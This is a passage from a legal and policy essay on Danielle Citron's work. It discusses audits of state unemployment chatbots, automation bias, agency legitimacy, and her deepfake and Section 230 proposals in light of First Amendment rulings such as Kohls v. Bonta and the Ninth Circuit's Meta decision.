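Court dockets can't show how often software goes wrong, because they include only the people who sued. In her doctoral dissertation, Gules-Guctas found that getting a legal remedy depended on claimants' persistence when they couldn't tell what had caused the decision, and critically on whether they could bring a due process claim. So Citron was right that due process matters, but a system that works only for unusually persistent people will miss many errors.

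Ho and colleagues build their central argument on Citron's criticism of the Mathews test. They conclude that individual challenges can't police mass decisions, because a court sees only a few plaintiffs, and that agencies must evaluate the systems themselves.

In a federal suit over Michigan's unemployment fraud software, the court refused to let the plaintiffs proceed as a class, leaving only four. The case then depended largely on the wording of the notices they had received. Ho and colleagues complain that nobody addressed the more important question of how the agency could have designed a better system.

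### A test of state chatbots

The same researchers searched state websites for chatbots that answer questions about unemployment insurance, and found them in 25 states. They asked each one three questions of increasing difficulty. They counted an answer as helpful if it dealt with the question directly or linked to a page that did.

- Fourteen of the 25 gave a helpful answer about how to file a claim.
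- Eight could say which documents a claimant needs.
- Six gave a relevant answer about whether someone who quits for health reasons is eligible.

Georgia's chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents, although the state had claimed that it identified requests correctly 99% of the time. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, failed all three questions. New Jersey's answered the documents question with a notice that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which might lead someone to think unemployment insurance was no longer available.

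Five states appeared to use generative AI, which composes its own answers, and the team asked those chatbots eleven harder questions. Mississippi's and Indiana's each got ten right, and South Dakota's got three. Florida's gave the correct formula, which required total earnings of at least 1.5 times $3,000, but applied it wrongly and answered that $7,000 wasn't enough. The team ran this test in July 2025, so newer models may no longer make this arithmetic error. Indiana's chatbot had already improved since August 2024, when several of its answers contradicted the state's handbook.

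These chatbots give advice and don't decide claims, so the audit isn't direct evidence about errors in eligibility decisions. But it shows a harm that hearings can't remedy, because someone whom a chatbot persuades not to apply never gets a denial to appeal. She generally can't hold the government to the bad advice either, because US courts rarely allow such claims.

The audit also had no human baseline, because nobody has comparable accuracy figures for state unemployment call centers. The IRS, the U.S. tax agency, does have such figures for its telephone staff. In 1987, government auditors found that they gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time. The IRS then built its own system of test calls, and by 2023 it reported about 90% accuracy on tax law questions. Ho and colleagues use this history to show that agencies can measure the quality of their advice.

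Ho and colleagues would match the testing to the risk. A tool that digitizes documents might need only spot checks, while software that decides claims might need field experiments and continuing human review. They also want agencies to measure how well people did the job before, and to keep testing after launch. One objection is that these duties would punish agencies for modernizing, because a badly run call center faces no such tests. Ho and colleagues take this seriously and would exempt small pilot projects from full testing before launch.

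Evaluation is probably the best available answer to the problem of scale, but unlike a hearing, it would often leave the agency evaluating its own system. That is a good reason to keep Citron's outside auditors. Ho and colleagues' claim that due process already requires evaluation goes beyond what most courts have said, and even they say only that an agency "likely" violates due process by skipping it.

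### Does training fix automation bias?

Citron wanted hearing officers to be trained about automation bias and to explain in writing why they relied on a computer. A medical experiment gives some reason to doubt that the training would work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's advice, but for half of them some of that advice contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others.

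Training didn't fully protect the doctors, but it may still have helped, since the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. The doctors were also under time pressure, so the results may not apply to hearing officers with a claimant in front of them. The experiment didn't test written reasons. An agency could cheaply test both of Citron's ideas, training and written reasons, by planting known errors in practice files and seeing which officers catch them.

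A test of due-process remedies would have to check what officers actually do with the software. In 1989 the IRS tried out a program that guided telephone staff through questions to ask taxpayers, and early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. Government auditors then pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff used the program properly, or at all.

### Citron's revision

By 2021 Citron had come to see her own approach as too narrow. She and Calo noticed that most writing on the subject, including theirs, followed one pattern: a machine replaces an official, a safeguard disappears, and a scholar proposes a way to restore it. They still support that work, but they think it neglects whether an agency should have its power at all. They also think it accepts the old standard of government as good enough, when better tools might justify a higher one.

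Calo and Citron start from the Constitution, which gives lawmaking power to Congress. The usual defense of letting agencies make binding rules is that a complex world needs their expertise and flexibility. Officials give up that expertise when they adopt software they don't understand, and they also give up flexibility if the software leaves no room for judgment. Officials in the Arkansas home-care case admitted they didn't know how their system worked. Calo and Citron conclude that agencies that automate this way undermine the case for their own authority, since Congress could just as well hire the software vendor directly.

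The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Calo and Citron concede that their examples come from lawsuits, which presumably involve the worst systems, and mostly from states, although their constitutional argument concerns federal agencies. Their footnotes cite a review which found that federal agencies had built 53% of their AI applications in-house. That weakens the claim that officials hand their thinking to vendors, though the people who use a system may not understand it even when their colleagues built it.

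Calo and Citron blame much of the bad automation on legislatures that underfund agencies. They don't want to abolish agencies or deny them technology, but they argue that agencies should adopt a tool only if it strengthens the qualities that justify the agencies' power. Their examples include a machine-learning system that police in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, used to identify officers at risk of misconduct, translation software for courts that lack interpreters, and computer models that help officials predict the effects of a policy. They don't endorse every such use, and recount how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

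Kevin De Liban, the lawyer in the Arkansas case, has since placed similar emphasis on the decision whether to automate. In *Humans in the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) write that the most effective way to limit harm is to consider whether an algorithm is appropriate.

This approach mostly avoids the doubt about audit trails. If an agency doesn't let a learned model deny benefits, nobody has to extract a reason from the model. The approach also reduces gaming, because applicants have no score to manipulate. Calo and Citron accept Kroll and colleagues' point that better engineering could in theory restore accountability, but after two decades of evidence they doubt that agencies will manage it.

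Huq's challenge remains unanswered. If a well-tested model would wrongly deny fewer people than overworked caseworkers do, then refusing to use it protects the agency's expertise but leaves more claimants wrongly denied, and Calo and Citron's test doesn't settle which should take priority. The test also doesn't supply the measurements that Ho and colleagues called for four years later, without which an agency can't know whether a tool has improved its decisions. The revision also does little for the people discussed in the 2014 article. Lenders and employers don't get their power from Congress, so an argument about the legitimacy of agencies gives them no reason to change how they score anyone.

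## Do her deepfake and Section 230 proposals violate the First Amendment?

When an American law limits speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and it usually loses. A few kinds of speech get little or no protection, including defamation, fraud, true threats and incitement to imminent violence, but a false statement isn't unprotected just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The lead opinion reasoned partly that people can answer a lie with the truth. But all nine justices accepted that government can regulate some of the harm that false statements cause, which leaves room for narrow laws against harmful deepfakes.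 Deepfakes are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, that show someone saying or doing something they did not.

Section 230 is a federal law, not part of the Constitution. It stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. If someone posts a defamatory review, the victim can sue the author but generally not the site. A separate clause protects sites that remove offensive material in good faith. Congress passed both in 1996, after a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be held liable as a publisher for its users' posts because it tried to filter out profanity.

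### What Citron proposed

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) opposed an outright ban on deepfakes. They thought it would prohibit routine edits that make a recording clearer, as well as experiments in art, history and education, and would probably be unconstitutional after *Alvarez*. They also worried about a ban that required proof of intent to deceive and of serious harm, because a creator's intent can be ambiguous and officials might use the law to punish parodies of themselves.

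Bobby Chesney and Citron preferred to target particular harms. Victims could sue for defamation or emotional distress, and prosecutors could use laws against cyberstalking, extortion or impersonating officials. Because the people who make deepfakes are often anonymous or abroad, Chesney and Citron also wanted platforms to bear some responsibility, which meant changing Section 230.

For that, Chesney and Citron used the reasonable-steps condition, which Citron had proposed in 2017 with Benjamin Wittes, founder of the legal site Lawfare. A service would keep its Section 230 protection only if it took "reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". The condition covered every kind of unlawful use and didn't define "reasonable". Chesney and Citron suggested some safeguards. The change would expire unless Congress renewed it, and data on removals would help Congress decide.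 Damages would be capped, victims would have to notify the platform before suing, and a further provision would deter frivolous suits meant to silence people.

In *How to Fix Section 230*, Citron (2023) narrowed the plan she had proposed with Wittes, writing that they hadn't grappled with the uncertainty it would create. Her new version would remove protection altogether from sites that "purposefully or deliberately solicit, encourage, or keep up" material they know or have reason to believe is stalking, harassment or an intimate privacy violation. The last category includes fake nude images made without the subject's consent.

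Other sites would keep their protection, but in cases about those three kinds of abuse they would have to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Congress would define the steps, and the FTC or another agency could add detail. A site would have to:

1. give people a way to report the abuse;
2. have a process for dealing with reports;
3. try to keep the abuse from recurring;
4. keep enough records for victims to identify their abusers;
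5. remove intimate images, real or fake, that someone shared without the subject's consent;
6. remove content that a court has ruled unlawful.

One of Citron's examples is a lawsuit against the dating app Grindr. A man named Herrick complained that someone was impersonating him on the app and posting his nude images, and Grindr received more than 100 emails about it. The court dismissed his case under Section 230, so nobody examined how Grindr had responded. Under her plan, he could have demanded the company's records, and a jury would have decided whether its response was reasonable.

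### Satire, definitions and existing law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged Congress in 2019 not to rush into regulating deepfakes and warned that broad definitions would burden parody and satire. Citron and the EFF largely agree in opposing a general ban, but they disagree over whether narrower laws are needed.

David Greene of the EFF argued in 2018 that new laws against deepfakes aren't necessary, because victims can already use the law on extortion, harassment and defamation. Chesney and Citron agree that these laws apply but say they often fail in practice. The victim may be unable to identify the creator, and a lawsuit is expensive and draws more attention to the video. Some claims also fit deepfakes poorly. The right of publicity generally requires that someone made money from the victim's likeness, and the tort of disclosing private facts doesn't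 easily cover a fake made from public photos.

This is a good reply on behalf of a private person whose face appears in a sex video, but a much weaker one for a political candidate, who has lawyers and an audience and can answer back.

### Election deepfakes in California

California passed two laws on political deepfakes in 2024. One of them, Assembly Bill 2839, let people sue over deceptive election content distributed with malice in the 120 days before an election. The content only had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Parody needed a label in text as large as the largest on the screen. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign ad, sued and said the label would fill his whole screen.

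In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny and reasoned that there were less restrictive remedies, including replies from the candidates and existing legal claims such as defamation.

Chesney and Citron more or less predicted this ruling in 2019, when they wrote that courts had struck down earlier bans on election lies and that the result might be the same for deepfakes. California's law was also broader than anything they recommended. The ruling is a bigger problem for another of their ideas, that regulators might require the makers of political deepfakes to disclose the fakery. Courts might uphold a requirement for a small label, but they won't uphold one for a label that covers the video.

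Assembly Bill 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez ruled that Section 230 blocked it, so he didn't have to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. Citron's 2023 plan wouldn't have saved the law, because most election deepfakes fall outside the three kinds of abuse the plan covers. Her 2017 condition was broader, but it too applied only to unlawful uses, and a state can't make political satire unlawful just by passing a statute.

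### Intimate images

Laws on intimate images have fared better in court. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. The privacy argument against fakes is less direct, because a fake reveals nothing true about the victim's body. But a realistic fake can make someone lose a job just as a real photo can, and it adds very little to public debate. Courts will probably treat narrow laws against such fakes much as they have treated laws against sharing real images.

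The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real images. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. This part of the act is close to the "surgical approach" that Chesney and Citron favored.

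The act's removal duty is more doubtful. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. Within 48 hours of a valid request, they must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, a duty the FTC enforces. The EFF objected that platforms would have too little time to check requests and would delete lawful images to be safe. President Trump gave critics another reason to worry when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

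The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that campaigns against image-based abuse, welcomed the new criminal offense, which it had sought for years, but warned that people could misuse the removal process and that victims might end up worse off. It also pointed to an exception that might protect an abuser who appears in the image himself. Citron was the group's vice president when she published her 2023 article, but its statement doesn't establish her own view, especially as that article had also proposed a removal duty.

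Citron's proposal differed from the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed. She based hers on the notice-and-takedown system in copyright law, which lets people contest the removal of what they posted and penalizes knowingly false claims. The act has no such safeguards, and it sets a 48-hour deadline that she did not propose. A platform that ignored the duty she proposed would have lost a defense against victims' lawsuits, while the act gives victims no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the FTC.

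Minnesota has gone further by regulating the software that makes the images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes a ban on technology that generates a realistic "intimate part" missing from the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Cortright's (2026) *xAI Argues Minnesota's Ban on 'Nudification' Violates the First Amendment*, xAI called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech".

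On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he found that the balance of equities heavily favored the state. AI Challenge Watch reports that he based the ruling mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the law is constitutional. xAI filed a notice of appeal the same day.

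Citron's proposals dealt with people who make or share harmful fakes and with sites that host them. Minnesota's law applies earlier, when a company lets a user create the image, even if no one publishes it. Applying the law at that stage might prevent more harm, but a court could uphold everything Citron proposed and still find this law too broad.

### Would the condition suppress lawful speech?

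Narrowing Section 230 doesn't in itself violate the First Amendment. Congress could repeal the law entirely, and Section 230 already doesn't protect newspapers when they are sued over their own articles. A site that failed the reasonable-steps condition would lose a defense, but the victim would still have to prove a claim. The First Amendment would also limit those claims. In *Smith v. California* (1959), for example, the Supreme Court held that a city couldn't punish a bookseller for selling an obscene book regardless of whether he knew what was in it.

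The more serious objection is that sites would remove lawful posts to avoid lawsuits. Suppose one complaint in a thousand leads to a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to defend. Leaving up a post after a complaint would then cost a site $100 on average. Most posts earn a site far less than that, so it would usually make sense to delete the post without checking whether the complaint was true. People could then get posts removed simply because they disliked them, which lawyers call a heckler's veto.

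The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, made a broader version of this objection when it criticized the Grindr lawsuit and the "reasonable moderation" bills the lawsuit inspired. It argued that people need widely available platforms to exercise their speech rights, and that a sweeping negligence standard would put those platforms at risk.

Citron concedes that her plan would lead to some heckler's vetoes but calls this "a risk worth taking", mainly because abuse silences people too. She cites a 2016 report in which 41% of women aged 15 to 29 censored themselves online to avoid harassment, compared with 33% of men the same age. In a Finnish study, 28% of female municipal officials who had been targets of misogynistic hate speech said they were less willing to make decisions that might provoke more abuse. A legislative aide whose nude photos appeared on a revenge porn site told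 her that he had given up on a political career.

Citron also suggests that a duty of care might produce more speech overall. In early experiments she ran with Jonathon Penney and Alexis Shore, people seemed more willing to express themselves intimately when they knew that the law and platforms protected their privacy. This evidence is useful, but the experiments didn't measure how many lawful posts sites would delete under such a duty. The argument is also stronger as policy than as constitutional law, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private harassers. The argument could help show that a law serves a compelling interest, but the law would still have to be narrow.

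Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, has long argued that sites don't need legal pressure because users and advertisers leave places full of abuse. Above the Law, a legal news site, published a reply to Citron's 2021 op-ed for Wired UK that called her premise "a completely false narrative" for the same reason. Citron answers that thousands of sites make their advertising money from intimate images they have solicited. Both can be right, since Facebook has a commercial reason to remove revenge porn and a revenge porn site doesn't. That difference favors her exclusion for bad actors over a duty that applies to every site.

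### How certain is "reasonable"?

Citron accepts that the 2017 condition was too vague. FOSTA, a 2018 law that removed some of Section 230's protection in sex trafficking cases, helped change her mind. She had advised Senate staff on the bill but calls the resulting law a disappointment. Its unclear wording gave platforms reason to shut down whole areas of discussion, and it made consensual sex work more dangerous without doing much about trafficking.

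In *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?*, Jeff Kosseff (2023), a leading historian of the law, judges Citron's revised proposal less likely than the 2017 version to stifle speech and innovation. But he fears that regulators close to the big companies could write rules that only those companies can afford to follow. Citron replies that small sites can do enormous damage, and cites Anon-IB, an image board that probably has few employees and has tormented thousands of women and girls. Kosseff finds her examples compelling enough that he doesn't propose exempting small platforms, though he still suspects that changing Section 230 would do more harm than good.

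Her exclusion for bad actors is also drafted more broadly than she describes it. She calls it narrow and has in mind sites whose whole purpose is abuse, but the text also covers a site that deliberately keeps up material it has "reason to believe" is harassment. An ordinary forum that reviews a complaint, disagrees with it and leaves the post up might fit that description. She defines harassment as a persistent course of conduct, aimed at one person, that causes serious emotional distress or fear of physical harm. Repeated, truthful criticism of a mayor could meet that definition. The mayor would still need a valid legal claim to win, but the forum would have lost its Section 230 defense. Limiting the exclusion to sites that mainly host abuse, as Citron had suggested in 2014, would fix most of the problem.

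### Early dismissal and the Ninth Circuit

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that Section 230 protects speech better than the First Amendment does, partly because it makes lawsuits cheaper to defend. A judge can dismiss a suit over a user's post before the site has to hand over documents. Early dismissal would rarely be possible under the reasonable-steps condition, because the two sides would disagree about what the site had done and a jury would have to decide.

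Citron admits this and expects companies to settle some weak cases to save money, but she replies that victims now bear the whole burden. Her 2023 plan limits the problem by keeping early dismissal for all claims except those involving the three kinds of abuse. In a footnote, she suggests that judges might decide the reasonable-steps question themselves after a brief look at the evidence, as they do with questions of jurisdiction over a defendant. That would meet much of Goldman's objection, but Citron isn't sure it is compatible with the constitutional right to a jury trial.

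A federal appeals court has since weakened the protection Section 230 gives platforms early in a lawsuit, without action by Congress. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms* (2026) arose from thousands of lawsuits accusing Meta of, among other things, designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to young people. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others. Meta appealed immediately, arguing that the law made it immune from being sued at all and that it would permanently lose this immunity if it had to go through a trial first. On 10 August 2026 the court dismissed the appeal, holding that Section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from suit. Meta can raise the issue again after a final judgment.

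EFF called the result "absurd" and contrary to the statute's text and the court's own earlier rulings. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) made a similar complaint, noting that the court had often used the phrase "immunity from suit". The judges acknowledged that they had used "immunity" loosely but said they had never before decided whether a company could appeal at this stage.

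The ruling changes less than Techdirt's headline suggests. Companies can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case at the start, and the judge in Meta's case had agreed in part. They lose the automatic right to appeal immediately if the judge refuses. The Ninth Circuit's rule applies to every kind of claim. Citron's plan would take away early dismissal, but only in cases about stalking, harassment and intimate images. The ruling rests on the wording of Section 230 and the rules for appeals, so it doesn't settle whether her condition would survive a First Amendment challenge.
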